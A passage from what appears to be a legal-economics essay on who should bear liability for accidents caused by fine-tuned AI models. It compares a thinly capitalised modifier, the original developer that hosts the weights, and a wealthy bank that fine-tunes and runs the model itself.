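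The modifier still needs a reason to be careful. Suppose that testing the fine-tuned model thoroughly costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.9%, which saves society an average of $12 million a year. A strictly liable modifier would skip the tests, because it has so little to lose that they would save it only $50,000 a year. Under a negligence rule that required the tests, the modifier would pay for them, because skipping them would expose it to an expected loss of $500,000 a year.

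The developer has a stronger reason to act. If it is liable for the full $12 billion, the tests save it $12 million a year, and it can run them itself because the fine-tuned model is on its own machines. It can also withhold a model from the modifier's customers until the model passes. A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that control over the weights may help decide who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through an interface. By that standard, the developer in the shipping case might count as the party that made the change.

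Control of the weights is a better guide than computing to when responsibility should pass, but it isn't enough. If the modifier had downloaded the weights and run the changed model itself, it would have had control but still only $50 million. The case for passing liability is much stronger if the modifier is a bank with $30 billion that downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model on its own payment records and runs the agent on its own servers. The bank can test the model, stop it and pay for the whole $12 billion loss, so it resembles a reactor's operator more closely than the original developer does.
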